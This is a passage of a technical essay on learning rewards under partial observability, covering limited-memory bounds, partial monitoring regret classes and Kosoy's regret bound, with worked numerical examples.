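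With two actions and two observations, there are 128 deterministic three-step plans, because a plan specifies an action at the start, after each of the two possible first observations, and after each of the four possible pairs of observations. One new objective minimized a policy's average deficiency from these 128 plans, and another minimized its maximum deficiency. Viteri and colleagues then tested each three-step policy on the hardest of all 32,768 four-step plans, which the planner had not used.

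| Policy chosen to minimise | Compared with | Lower error | Tie | Higher error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average deficiency | Best policy for the Brier reward | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum deficiency | Best policy for the Brier reward | 19 | 1 | 2 |
| Average deficiency | Policy with small maximum deficiency and at least the same Brier reward | 6 | 1 | 15 |

The last row is less encouraging. The rival policy there minimises the maximum deficiency while earning at least as much Brier reward as the policy it is compared with, and it usually wins. The comparison uses one fixed policy per class, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the Brier requirement. But it suggests that how an objective combines the errors matters a lot, and that a policy can often do well on this test without giving up Brier reward.

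Lower error on the hardest plan also does not show that one policy dominates another. Viteri and colleagues compared 88 pairs of policies, each with one policy from a new objective and one chosen for its Brier reward. In 84 pairs, to within numerical accuracy, neither policy's history could reproduce the other's exactly. The other four pairs were equivalent. So the new objectives nearly always chose a different compromise, which happened to do better on the hardest plan.

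Longer lives gave mixed results. For each class, Viteri and colleagues fixed six three-step policies and counted the classes in which a longer policy could imitate all six with an error of at most 0.02. With four steps, the best Brier policies did so in 6 of the 22 classes, and the policies from each new objective did so in 4. With five steps, the counts rose to 10 for the Brier policies and to 14 and 16 for the new objectives. An extra step can also make imitation worse, because the planner chooses a new policy for each length. In one class, the best four-step Brier policy imitated the best three-step one with an error of 0.072.

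Viteri and colleagues designed these comparisons after looking at the cases, and they say the results don't establish a general advantage. An earlier benchmark, whose test they had fixed in advance, gives more reason for caution. To pass, the new objective, based on sixteen target experiments, had to beat both the information and the Brier rewards on ten classes of four worlds. It failed, with no wins, five ties and five losses against the Brier reward.

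Part of the reversal may be due to the studies measuring different abilities. The earlier benchmark measured how well an agent could answer yes-or-no questions about which world was actual, which is close to what the Brier reward scores. The 22-class study measured how well an agent could imitate other policies, which is close to what the new objectives optimise.

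## Proofs about limited memory

The comparisons between policies assumed that the agent keeps its complete history, and Kosoy's experiments also use a score looked up from the complete history. An agent with limited memory can fail in two unrelated ways. It may forget something that determined what its reward refers to, in which case no later experiment helps. Or it may know exactly what to measure but lack the memory to add up many weak observations.

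### Forgetting what the reward refers to

Suppose a display shows the letter A or B at startup and then stays blank forever. A means the left light is valuable, and B means the right light is. A single switch controls both lights, so exactly one is always on. The reward is 1 when the valuable light is on and 0 otherwise.

This reward is semi-instrumental because it depends on both the remembered history and the instrumental state. For any fixed history, the reward is a continuous affine function of the state, so Kosoy's Theorem 1 guarantees an experiment for each history separately. The agent looks at the left light if it remembers A and at the right light if it remembers B.

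An agent that has forgotten the letter can look at both lights as often as it likes, but whatever it sees was equally likely after A and after B. If the left light is on, the true reward is 1 after A and 0 after B, so any estimate is off by at least 1/2 in one of the two cases. This error is as bad as in Example 1, but here the agent once had the information, and a single bit of memory would have kept it. A mark left in the environment would work as well. If the agent sticks tape on the valuable light at the start and the tape stays in place, it can later check whether the taped light is on.

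Kosoy still thinks the narrower class of instrumental rewards is worth studying, because any behaviour is optimal for some semi-instrumental reward. For example, a robot might drive into a wall whatever it observes. One semi-instrumental reward is 1 after every history whose latest action is the one this robot would have chosen, and 0 after every other history. The robot earns the maximum reward at every step in every environment, so it is optimal under any prior. The same construction works for any policy, so we can't infer anything about an agent's intelligence from the fact that it maximises some semi-instrumental reward.

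A constant instrumental reward also makes the robot optimal, but it makes every other policy optimal too. Under the semi-instrumental reward, the robot does strictly better than any policy that ever steers away from the wall. Kosoy says only that being optimal for an instrumental reward "seems like a stronger condition" and doesn't prove how much stronger it is.

### Too little memory to add up evidence

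Now suppose the agent knows that its reward is 1 in a good hidden state and 0 in a bad one. The state never changes, and a sensor reports it with an error rate of 0.4. This reward is estimable from one reading, with a score of 3 for "good" and −2 for "bad". An agent that can count could make its error arbitrarily small by taking a majority vote over enough readings.

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, work out how well an agent can do if it can't count that high. The agent has m memory states, each with a fixed guess, "good" or "bad". After each reading, the agent uses a fixed rule to choose its next state, based only on its current state, the reading and possibly a random number. The long-run error is the limit of the probability that the guess is wrong as the number of readings grows.

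The answer depends on how extreme the readings can be. A reading's *likelihood ratio* is its probability in the good state divided by its probability in the bad state. Let c be the largest likelihood ratio divided by the smallest, and let p₀ and p₁ be the prior probabilities of the two hidden states. The smallest achievable long-run error is

(2√(p₀ · p₁ · c^(m−1)) − 1) / (c^(m−1) − 1),

provided that c^(m−1) is at least as large as the prior odds in favour of the likelier state. With even priors, this simplifies to 1/(1 + c^((m−1)/2)).

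For the sensor, the two likelihood ratios are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, so c is 2.25 and the smallest error is 1/(1 + 1.5^(m−1)). The table compares this error with that of a simple counter, which moves up one memory state for "good", moves down one for "bad", and stays where it is if the move would take it past either end.

| Memory states | Smallest long-run error | Error of a plain counter |
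|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.165 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.0005 | 0.017 |

An agent with two memory states does no better than one that relies on its latest reading. With ten states and unlimited readings, an agent has about the same error as a majority vote over 92 readings. If the agent earns 1 for each correct guess, its loss per step never falls below 0.025, however long it runs.

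The condition on the prior also matters. If the agent starts out 90% sure that the state is good, the prior odds are 9 to 1. With three memory states, c^(m−1) is 5.1, which is less than 9, so the agent can do no better than ignore the sensor and always guess "good". A fourth state lowers its error from 0.1 to 0.0986.

### Why the best rule waits for extreme readings

The survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) outlines the proof. The odds of a memory state are the share of its time the agent spends there when the hidden state is good, divided by the share it spends there when the hidden state is bad. The proof orders the memory states from lowest odds to highest.

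In the long run, the agent must cross the boundary between two neighbouring memory states upwards as often as downwards. An upward crossing starts from a memory state on the lower side and needs a reading that triggers the move. The ratio of its frequency when the hidden state is good to its frequency when the hidden state is bad is therefore at most the lower neighbour's odds times the largest likelihood ratio. For a downward crossing, the same ratio is at least the upper neighbour's odds times the smallest likelihood ratio. Upward and downward crossings are equally frequent, so the upper neighbour's odds can be at most c times the lower neighbour's, where c is the largest likelihood ratio divided by the smallest.

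So with m memory states, the odds of "good" in the top state can be at most c^(m−1) times the odds in the bottom state. For the 40% sensor and ten states, this factor is 1,478. If the agent splits it evenly, the odds are about 38 to 1 for "good" in the top state and 38 to 1 for "bad" in the bottom state, which gives the error of 0.025.

The agent reaches this limit only if the odds on the two sides of every boundary differ by the full factor of c. This requires moving up only on the readings that most strongly favour "good", moving down only on those that most strongly favour "bad", and ignoring the rest. Moving on a weaker reading brings the odds on the two sides closer together. Ignoring most of the data makes sense here because the agent has limited memory but an unlimited supply of readings. It would be foolish if readings were scarce.

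For example, suppose 2% of readings carry a label and are wrong 1% of the time, while the other 98% are unlabelled and wrong 40% of the time. The largest likelihood ratio is now 99, and c is 9,801. With two memory states, the agent can ignore the unlabelled readings, remember the last labelled one, and be wrong 1% of the time. With three, it can reduce its error rate to about 1 in 10,000, still using only the labelled readings.

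The agent must also spend nearly all its time in the two end states, where its guesses are most reliable. The plain counter fails at this because it keeps returning to the middle states. Under Hellman and Cover's rule, the agent leaves an end state only when a reading points the other way and a random draw with a very small probability also comes up. Lowering this probability lowers the long-run error, but at zero the agent would stay for ever in whichever end state it reached first. So the agent can get as close to the smallest error as it likes, but in general no rule attains it. Lowering the probability also makes the agent slower to correct an early mistake, because it leaves the end states less often.

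Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, prove that for any number of memory states there are problems where every deterministic rule with that many states is wrong almost half the time, while a randomized rule with two states is almost never wrong. Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, shows that for any one problem, a fixed number of extra bits of memory makes up for the lack of randomness, however large the memory already is. The two results are compatible because that fixed number depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily large.

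The assumption that the rule never changes matters a lot. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* describes a rule by Cover that changes over time and eventually settles on the right answer with four memory states. The agent divides the readings into longer and longer blocks, checks alternately for a block that is all "good" and one that is all "bad", and changes its guess only when it finds one. The blocks lengthen fast enough that misleading matches occur only finitely many times, but slowly enough that correct ones keep occurring. A similar rule with two memory states finds the better of two coins by alternating between testing the coins and tossing the current favourite. But the agent needs a clock to know which block it is in, and keeping the clock in its own memory would take more and more memory over time.

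### Trading memory for samples

In Hellman and Cover's problem, adding a few memory states helps a great deal. Learning other hidden quantities takes so much memory that an agent with less would need an impractically large number of observations.

An agent faces a panel of n hidden switches, each on or off at random. From each observation, it learns which switches were randomly selected and, without error, their parity, meaning whether an odd number of them are on. The agent's reward depends on the parity of some set of switches. For example, the reward could be 1 if an odd number of all n switches are on and 0 otherwise.

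An agent with enough memory can solve this problem easily. Each observation gives it a linear equation in n unknowns, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The agent stores about n equations and solves them by Gaussian elimination. For 1,000 switches, this takes a little over 1,000 observations and about a million bits of memory. An agent with little more than 1,000 bits can instead guess one complete setting of the switches at a time and test it on new observations until it fails, but there are 2^1000 possible settings.

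Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proves that there is no good compromise. An agent with fewer than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of observations that grows exponentially with n. For 1,000 switches, n²/25 is 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* gives the exponential number as 2^(n/25), which is about a trillion. (The theorem is about large n, so these figures only indicate the scale.)

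Raz's argument begins with agents whose memory consists of linear equations that they know to be true. To reach a particular memory state with, say, n/5 independent equations, an agent must repeatedly receive observations that happen to fit those equations. Each such coincidence has an exponentially small probability, and the probability of all of them occurring is about 2^(−cn²) for some positive constant c. An agent is therefore unlikely to reach any state with that many equations unless it has an enormous number of such states available, which requires a multiple of n² bits of memory. The hard part of the proof shows that cleverer ways of using memory don't help much.

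Raz states the theorem for an agent that must recover every switch, but it also applies to the single reward above. If an agent could learn the parity of all n switches with little memory, it could use the same method to learn any one switch, after relabelling each observation in a simple way. It could then learn the switches one after another, reusing the memory each time, until it had recovered them all.

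Raz also considers an observer who sees the next selection of switches and must predict its parity. With too little memory and fewer than exponentially many observations, the observer does only exponentially slightly better than a coin toss. An agent that had to choose between two actions based on that parity would therefore lose about half the available reward.

All of this depends on the observations being random. An agent that could choose which switches to ask about could get the parity of the whole panel from a single observation and store it in one bit of memory. Since the agent in this report is meant to design its own experiments, Raz's theorem is best read as a warning about environments where the agent can't choose its observations, and as a measure of how much memory and how many observations a well-chosen experiment can save.

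### When recent history is nearly enough

An agent can often discard nearly all of its history of observations and actions. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) gives a condition under which the last few are almost as good as the full history. A belief is a probability distribution over the hidden states, and each belief implies a distribution over observations. The condition is that for any two beliefs, the total variation distance between their observation distributions is at least β times the total variation distance between the beliefs, for some fixed β above 0. For example, a sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has a β of 1/2.

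Suppose the agent forgets everything before the last t steps. It starts from equal probabilities for all S states and updates them using only those t steps. Golowich and colleagues prove that the summed difference between its probabilities and those of an agent with perfect memory is, on average, at most

(1 − β⁴)^t · S.

With a β of 1/2, the expected total variation distance falls to 0.01 within 97 steps for ten states and within 168 steps for a thousand. The result holds for every policy, however actions change the state, because the observations keep correcting the wrong starting belief.

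With finitely many states, β is above 0 exactly when no row of the observation matrix is a weighted sum of the other rows. By the column criterion, this is also exactly when every reward function on the states can be estimated from a single observation, so the beeping box fails the condition even though any two of its conditions look different. Golowich and colleagues show that if we require only that every *pair* of states look different, finding a nearly optimal policy can still take exponential time, under a standard conjecture about computation.

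The display with the letters also fails. If the letter is part of the hidden state, nothing the agent observes after startup depends on it, so β is 0. Once a window of recent history no longer includes startup, it can't reveal the letter, however long it is.

Hellman and Cover's sensor does satisfy the condition, with a β of 0.2, and the bound then gives a window of 2,876 readings. This doesn't contradict their theorem, because a window that long has 2^2876 possible contents and the table only goes up to 20 memory states. An agent with a short window doesn't have to remember its whole history, but it can still need a lot of memory. The bound is pessimistic, though, since a majority vote over the last 92 readings is wrong only 2.5% of the time.

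Golowich and colleagues assume that the agent knows the environment's probabilities. Their follow-up, *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022), uses the same shrinking of errors, but its agent has to learn those probabilities.

### Which distinctions an agent has to remember

These results establish what an agent can achieve with a given memory. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) instead assumes that the agent performs well and proves what its memory must contain.

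His agent bets on its future observations. A test specifies a sequence of actions and an outcome, such as "press the left button twice and see the lamp light both times", and the agent bets for or against the outcome. Its regret is the fraction by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible chance.

Suppose the lamp will light with probability 0.75 after one history and 0.25 after another, and the agent's memory merges the two. The agent must then use the same betting strategy after both, even if that strategy is random. Its chance of winning averages 0.5 over the two histories, a third less than the 0.75 it could have been, so its average regret is 1/3. In general, if one probability is at least 1/2 + d and the other is at most 1/2 − d, the average regret over the merged pair is at least 2d/(1 + 2d). By Nayebi's theorem, the agent's regret is at least this bound times the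 proportion of cases in which its memory merges such a pair. If that happens in 30% of cases and d is 0.25, the agent's regret is at least 0.1.

The argument also works in reverse. An agent with an average regret of 0.02 can put a total probability of at most 0.03 on wrong bets where the right bet wins at least 75% of the time. However, even perfect bets don't reveal the probabilities behind them, because a chance of 0.6 and a chance of 0.9 both call for a bet in favour. To recover the probabilities, Nayebi offers the agent a choice between the test and lotteries with various known odds, and notes where it switches. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the average squared error is at most 0.0025, which corresponds to an error of about 0.05.

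Nayebi stresses that a memory is necessary only relative to the tests the agent faces. To predict well, an agent must remember what affects its later observations, but it need not remember what a semi-instrumental reward refers to. After the display has gone blank, for example, the letters A and B lead to the same predictions about every later observation. An agent could forget the letter and still win every bet as often as possible, but it would not know which light is valuable.

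### Losses that more memory cannot remove

Even an agent with perfect memory may have a history that fits several hidden states. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, calculate how much worse such an agent does than one that sees the state. The two do equally well exactly when some action is best in practically every state that fits the history, however many such states there are.

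When there are only two actions, the exact cost is

½ · (E|D| − |E D|),

where D is the cost of one action minus the cost of the other in a given state, and E averages over the states that fit the history. Suppose the history leaves two states, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The wrong action costs 1 in the likelier state and 4 in the other. Then E|D| is 0.7 + 1.2 = 1.9, E D is 0.5 in absolute value, and the unavoidable cost is 0.7. The agent does best to act as if the *less* likely state were true, because that mistake is cheaper on average. In Kosoy's Example 1 with an even prior, the wrong button costs 1 under either hypothesis, and the formula gives the familiar loss of 1/2 per step.

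Meng and colleagues prove a lower bound on the loss when there are more than two actions. If one group of states has probability p₁ and its best action beats every other by at least Δ₁, and a second group has probability p₂ and a different best action that beats every other by at least Δ₂, the loss is at least the smaller of p₁Δ₁ and p₂Δ₂.

These results were checked in a physical simulation where an object's orientation is hidden. Each of two test sets contained 38,400 combinations of history and goal, half of them designed to leave two orientations possible. The best actions for the two orientations conflicted in 13.49% of all combinations in one set and 15.13% in the other, so in most of the ambiguous cases, knowing the orientation wouldn't have changed the decision.

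An agent can therefore often manage without a full description of its uncertainty. Meng and colleagues study an agent that chooses between two actions, each of which moves an object to an uncertain point on a plane, and pays the squared distance from that point to a goal. For an end point Y and a goal g, the expected cost is

E‖Y‖² − 2g · E Y + ‖g‖².

The last term is the same for both actions, so it drops out of the comparison. That leaves three numbers, the difference in expected squared length and the differences in the two average coordinates. These numbers, which they call a Hilbert state, determine the better action for every goal. The average positions alone aren't enough. An action that lands one unit to the left or right with equal probability has the same average position as one that lands in the middle, but its expected cost is higher by 1 for every goal. In the simulation, ignoring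 this extra cost changed the chosen action in only about 0.5% of cases.

If the histories and goals are varied enough, the smallest summary that can reproduce the cost differences exactly, as sums of products of a history's numbers and a goal's numbers, has three numbers. Meng and colleagues don't rule out a smaller summary that preserves only the choice of action.

Such an agent couldn't always update the three numbers if it remembered nothing else. They are calculated from the whole history, and two histories that give the same three numbers can give different ones after the same next observation. Hellman and Cover's agent has to do its updating within the memory it has, which is why its limits are so much stricter.

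## Proofs about the cost of finding out

Even an agent with perfect memory and a reliable test has to give something up to learn. Clippy, for example, ruins paperclips every time it opens the shutter.

Suppose an experiment costs one unit of reward, and the agent runs n experiments before it settles down to T rounds of ordinary work. Its estimate of how two actions compare is then off by about 1/√n, so in each later round it may lose about that much by choosing the worse action. The total loss is about

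n + T/√n.

One more experiment adds 1 to the first term and subtracts T/(2n^(3/2)) from the second. The total is smallest when these two changes are equal in size, at n = (T/2)^(2/3), where it equals 3·(T/2)^(2/3). For T = 1,000,000, the agent should run about 6,300 experiments, and its expected loss is about 19,000.

If getting feedback adds nothing to the loss, every round is also an experiment. The error in round t is about 1/√t, and these errors add up to about 2√T over T rounds, or 2,000 when T is one million. Theorists ignore the constant and say the loss is of order √T. The difference grows with time. In a run 1,000 times as long, the loss grows about 32-fold when feedback adds nothing to it and 100-fold when experiments do.

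If each experiment adds c to the agent's loss instead of 1, the smallest possible total loss is multiplied by c^(1/3). When c is 8, the agent runs a quarter as many experiments and gets a worse estimate, but its total loss only doubles.

These figures are for the worst case, in which the two actions differ by about 1/√n. A much larger difference would show up in n experiments, and a much smaller one would hardly matter. If the difference is fixed while T grows, the number of experiments the agent needs grows only logarithmically with T. If the agent's prior spreads evenly over a range of differences, those near 1/√n are rare, and the average loss per later round is closer to 1/n than to 1/√n. The lowest total loss is then of order √T, even though every experiment adds to the loss.

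### Signals instead of losses

The theory of *partial monitoring* determines when an agent can avoid the T^(2/3) loss. In each round, the agent picks an action and the environment picks an *outcome*. One table gives the loss for each pair of action and outcome, and another gives the signal the agent receives. The agent knows both tables but sees only the signal. Its actions don't affect later outcomes. Regret is the agent's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight.

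*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) uses the example of a spam filter that can label an email or ask someone who knows the answer.

| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label it "spam" | 0 | 1 | none |
| Label it "not spam" | 1 | 0 | none |
| Ask | c | c | the right answer |

If a share p of the emails is spam, labelling an email "spam" loses 1 − p on average, labelling it "not spam" loses p, and asking loses c. If c is 0.3, asking is the best action when p lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the difficult decisions are near those two values. When p is close to 0.3, asking loses almost the same as labelling everything "not spam", so the agent can ask many questions with little extra loss. If p differs from 0.3 by Δ, finding out which of these two actions is better takes about 1/Δ² questions. Each loses at most Δ more than the best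 action, so the total extra loss is about 1/Δ. If the agent instead stays with the wrong action, it loses at most about ΔT extra. The regret is therefore largest when Δ is about 1/√T, where it is of order √T.

If c is instead 0.6, asking is never the best action, because one of the labels always loses 0.5 or less. Choosing between the labels is hardest near p = 0.5, and even there each question loses at least 0.1 more than guessing the better label. Each experiment therefore again adds at least a fixed amount of regret, and the agent's total regret is of order T^(2/3).

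Lattimore and Szepesvári put the jump in the loss's growth rate at c = 1/2, but the loss over a fixed number of rounds doesn't jump there. At c = 0.501, for example, asking a question adds 0.001 more loss than guessing when p is 0.5, and the rough formula gives a total loss of about 1,900 over a million rounds, no worse than with free feedback.

### Global and local observability

Write ℓ_a(o) for the loss of action a when the outcome is o, and Φ_a(o) for the signal. A game is *globally observable* if for every pair of actions a and b there are scores w for which

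ℓ_a(o) − ℓ_b(o) = Σ_c w(c, Φ_c(o)) for every outcome o.

This applies the column criterion to the difference between two losses, using the signals of all the actions together. An agent that chooses action c with probability P_c can estimate the difference without bias from a single round by dividing the score by P_c.

Two actions are *neighbours* if the set of outcome frequencies where one is best borders the set where the other is best. With three outcomes, the possible frequencies form a triangle, and the sets for two neighbours share a boundary line inside it. A game is *locally observable* if the agent can estimate the difference in reward between any two neighbours using only their own signals and those of actions that tie with them all along the boundary. So when a comparison is close, the agent can settle it with actions that are nearly optimal.

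In the spam game with c = 0.3, "ask" and "spam" are neighbours. The agent can estimate the difference between them using only the signal from asking, by scoring −0.3 when the answer is "spam" and 0.7 when it is "not spam". With c = 0.6, the neighbours are the two labels, which give no signal. The agent can still compare them by asking, but asking is not one of the actions that tie at the boundary, so the game is globally but not locally observable.

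Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Partial monitoring*, show that games with finitely many actions and outcomes fall into four classes, apart from logarithmic factors:

| Class | Condition | Worst-case regret of the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best for all outcome frequencies | 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable, but not trivial | order √T |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | order T^(2/3) |
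| Hopeless | Not globally observable | order T |

Their proof covers every finite game whose outcomes are drawn at random with fixed frequencies. When an adversary chooses the outcomes in advance, the proof excludes games with duplicate actions or actions that are best only in a tie, such as asking in the spam game when c = 1/2. Lattimore and Szepesvári covered these games, and the spam game at c = 1/2 is easy.

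The proof of the lower bound for hard games also shows why no schedule of experiments helps. It takes two sets of outcome frequencies, about Δ apart and on opposite sides of a boundary, that produce the same signals when the agent uses either neighbouring action or any action that ties with them. Each use of any other action loses at least a fixed amount more and provides information proportional to Δ². If the agent uses these other actions more than T^(2/3) times, its extra loss is already on the order of T^(2/3). If it uses them less often, the adversary can set Δ to about T^(−1/3), which keeps the agent's total information below a constant. The agent then often picks the wrong side and loses about Δ per round, which also adds up to about T^(2/3).

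Dynamic pricing, one of Bartók and colleagues' examples, is hard because the seller may have to charge a worse price to compare two better ones. The seller names a price of 1, 2 or 3 to each buyer and learns only whether the buyer accepts. The seller loses the difference when the buyer would have paid more, and a fixed amount, say 1, when there is no sale. Suppose the most a buyer would pay is 1 for 60% of buyers, 2 for 10% and 3 for 30%. The seller then loses an average of 0.7 per buyer at a price of 1 or 3, and 0.9 at a price of 2. To compare 1 with 3, the seller needs to know how many buyers have a limit of 1 and how many have a limit of 2. The seller can learn this only by charging 2, and so has to keep charging a price that loses an extra 0.2 per buyer.

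A single ambiguous signal can make a game hopeless. Bartók and colleagues describe one with two actions and six outcomes. For outcomes one to six, in order, the first action loses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the second loses 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The agent can identify the first four outcomes but can't tell the fifth from the sixth. Suppose the second outcome occurs in four rounds out of seven. The first action is then better by an average of 3/7 per round if the rest have the fifth outcome, and worse by 3/7 if they have the sixth. The agent gets the same signals in both cases, so in at least one of them it loses an average of at least 3/14 more per round than the better action would, however long it plays.

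All four rates assume the worst possible behaviour from the environment. For fixed outcome frequencies, the regret of Bartók and colleagues' algorithm in easy games grows only logarithmically with T.

### Acting well without knowing the reward

The observability conditions concern differences between losses. Lattimore and Szepesvári give a game in which the agent can estimate every difference but not its own loss:

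| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the first action | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Loss of the second action | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Signal after either action | A | B | A | B |

Signal A means that the first action's loss is 1/2 higher than the second's, and signal B means that it is 1/2 lower, so the agent learns in every round which action was better without incurring extra loss. But outcomes 1 and 2 also add a hidden loss of 1/2 to both actions. After signal A, the first action's loss may have been 1 or 1/2, and no experiment can determine which. The game is easy even though any estimate of the agent's own loss has a worst-case bias of at least 1/4.

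A reward that fails the test of estimability can still be learnable for the purpose of choosing actions, provided the agent's actions don't affect the part it can't estimate. In Kosoy's Example 1, however, the two buttons differ only in the unobservable part of the reward.

### Beyond finite games

Later work extended the classification to larger families of games. Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring*, allow infinitely many outcomes but finitely many actions. In each round the environment chooses a hidden vector, and every loss and signal is a linear function of it. They prove that a practical algorithm achieves regret of order √T in locally observable games and T^(2/3) in globally observable ones, even against an adversary.

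One of their examples shows that a game classed as "easy" can still make differences in loss hard to estimate. The agent's signal is a mixture of its own loss, with weight ε, and the average loss of all actions, with weight 1 − ε. The signals of two actions differ by ε times the difference between their losses, so the agent can recover the loss difference by dividing by ε. The game is therefore locally observable, and so "easy", for every ε above 0. But when ε = 0.01, the agent has to multiply the difference it sees by 100, which also multiplies any random variation by 100.

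Without linearity, the four classes no longer cover every game. Di Gennaro and colleagues report Lattimore's result that for every exponent between 1/2 and 1, some game with finitely many actions and infinitely many outcomes has a minimax regret of about T to that power. A problem can therefore be worse than hard without being hopeless. Games with infinitely many *actions* were still unclassified, even in the linear case, when *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) appeared.

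In *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026), the agent sees some relevant information, such as an email's text, before each decision. The rates √T and T^(2/3) were already achievable in this setting, but the general method requires solving an optimisation problem in every round, which may be intractable. The paper's algorithms use simpler rules. In globally observable games, the agent mostly follows its current estimates but uses a small share of its choices to explore. In locally observable games, the worse an action looks, the less often the agent chooses it. The guarantees assume that the agent's class of models contains the true relation between the information and the outcome frequencies.

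The main application is a service that can answer a question with a cheap language model or pay 1 to use an expensive one, which is assumed to be always correct. The service learns whether the cheap answer was wrong only if it pays. If a wrong answer costs 5, the two choices have the same expected cost when the cheap model is wrong 20% of the time. At that point the service can check the cheap answer at no extra expected cost, so this game is easy, like the spam filter with cheap questions.

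### Kosoy's regret bound

In partial monitoring, an action affects only the current round. Kosoy's Theorem 2 covers environments where actions change the state and experiments may take many steps. Like the ball-sorting robot, the agent sees the state but doesn't know its reward. Each state's reward is instrumental, so it depends on transition probabilities that the agent hasn't learned yet. For every state, the agent knows an experiment that starts there and gives an unbiased estimate of that state's reward.

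Kosoy measures regret per step, which means multiplying the discounted total by 1 − γ. The theorem says that for some universal constant C, as γ approaches 1, the Bayesian regret is asymptotically at most

C · ∛[ (τ + t_est) · (D_MB + 1) · (D_RVO + 1) · (1 − γ) · ln(1/(1 − γ)) ].

The logarithm is inside the cube root. The other quantities are:

- **t_est**, the estimation time, is the longest average duration of an experiment, over all starting states and all environments. It has to be finite.
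- **τ**, the bias span, is the most total reward that an agent can lose by starting in a bad state instead of a good one, if it acts optimally from then on. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can get from any state to any other in ten steps on average, τ is at most 10.
- **D_MB**, the Minkowski–Bouligand dimension, measures how many reward functions the agent considers possible. The number of functions needed to approximate all of them to within ε grows like 1/ε to the power D_MB. For a finite list of candidates it is 0, and for a family that varies smoothly with one unknown number it is usually 1.
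- **D_RVO** measures how far the reward of one state reveals the rewards of others. It is the length of the longest list of states in which each state's reward can still surprise an agent that knows the earlier ones approximately. If the robot has only two hypotheses, one state where they disagree settles everything, so D_RVO is 1. If the states' rewards are unrelated, it equals the number of states.

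The algorithm adds experiments to a standard method called *posterior sampling*. The agent draws one hypothesis about the environment at random, using its current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a random number of steps. This number is equally likely to be any integer from 1 to 2L − 1, so it averages L. The agent then runs the reward experiment for the state it has reached, updates its probabilities on everything it has observed, and draws again.

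Randomizing the episode length prevents bias in which states the agent tests. If every episode lasted an even number of steps, an agent that alternated between two states might only ever test one of them. With a random length, every step that an episode reaches has a probability of at least 1/(2L) of being the last, so the experiments sample all the states in which the agent spends its time.

The cube root comes from the same trade-off as before. Let T = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. It runs about T/L experiments. Each takes up to t_est steps on average and may leave the agent in a bad state, which costs up to about τ more. Spread over all steps, this comes to about (τ + t_est)/L. With D = (D_MB + 1) · D_RVO, the error in the estimated rewards is about √(D · L · ln T / T), because fewer experiments mean larger errors. Kosoy sets

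L = ∛[ (τ + t_est)² · T / (D · ln T) ],

which makes the two losses equal. Both are then of order T^(−1/3) per step, or T^(2/3) over the whole run, apart from the logarithm. This is the rate for hard games.

For example, suppose τ is 10, t_est is 5, and the robot has two hypotheses. If γ = 0.999999, then T is a million, and the formula gives an average of about 250 steps between experiments. If T is a thousand times larger, the average is about 2,200. A longer-lived agent runs more experiments in total but spends a smaller share of its life on them.

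### What the bound leaves out

The exponent 2/3 can't be improved for an agent that must handle every prior. Suppose there are two rooms, each worth the probability that a lamp lights when the agent tests it. A test takes one step and earns nothing. The agent knows that one room is worth 1/2 + Δ and the other 1/2 − Δ, but not which is which. This has the structure of a hard game, and if Δ is about T^(−1/3), the agent loses order T^(2/3) whether it tests or not. Kosoy's bound doesn't depend on the prior, so it must cover such cases. For one fixed prior, the bound can be far too high. If Δ stays the same while T grows, for example, occasional tests keep the loss near the logarithm of T.

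The bound can also be too low for short lives, because it holds only in the limit. It leaves out the complexity of the transition probabilities, which the agent also has to learn. According to Kosoy, they add a second term that shrinks like √(1 − γ) and so eventually becomes negligible, but this may take a long time. Leaving logarithms aside, if the second term's constant is 10 times the first's, the two terms are equal at T = 10⁶, and if it is 100 times as large, at T = 10¹². Kosoy warns that the second term may matter in practice, since its constant can grow with the number of states, which may be exponentially large in realistic models.

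A finite τ rules out irreversible mistakes, including irreversible experiments, so the theorem does not cover an agent that could break its only scale or be destroyed while using it. The theorem also requires an unbiased estimate of the reward itself, though the game with the hidden charge suggests that estimates of the differences in reward between actions might sometimes be enough.

The theorem's most restrictive assumption is that the agent sees the state. The robot meets this assumption because it knows which kind of ball it is weighing. Clippy can't be sure which hidden state it has tested when it opens the shutter, so the theorem doesn't cover the Clippy example, which motivates it. Kosoy left the case with hidden states (POMDPs) for a later essay because the regret analysis is more technical.

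## Calculations on standard test problems

Kosoy's regret bound assumes that the agent has an experiment for every reward it cares about. We can calculate whether ordinary tasks meet that assumption, because researchers have published dozens of small POMDPs as files that list every probability and reward. In *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, Baisero and Amato (2021) checked 63 of them to see whether a popular way of describing an agent's situation leaves out its rewards. A task meets Kosoy's assumption exactly when that description includes the rewards.

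### Tests, outcome vectors and rank

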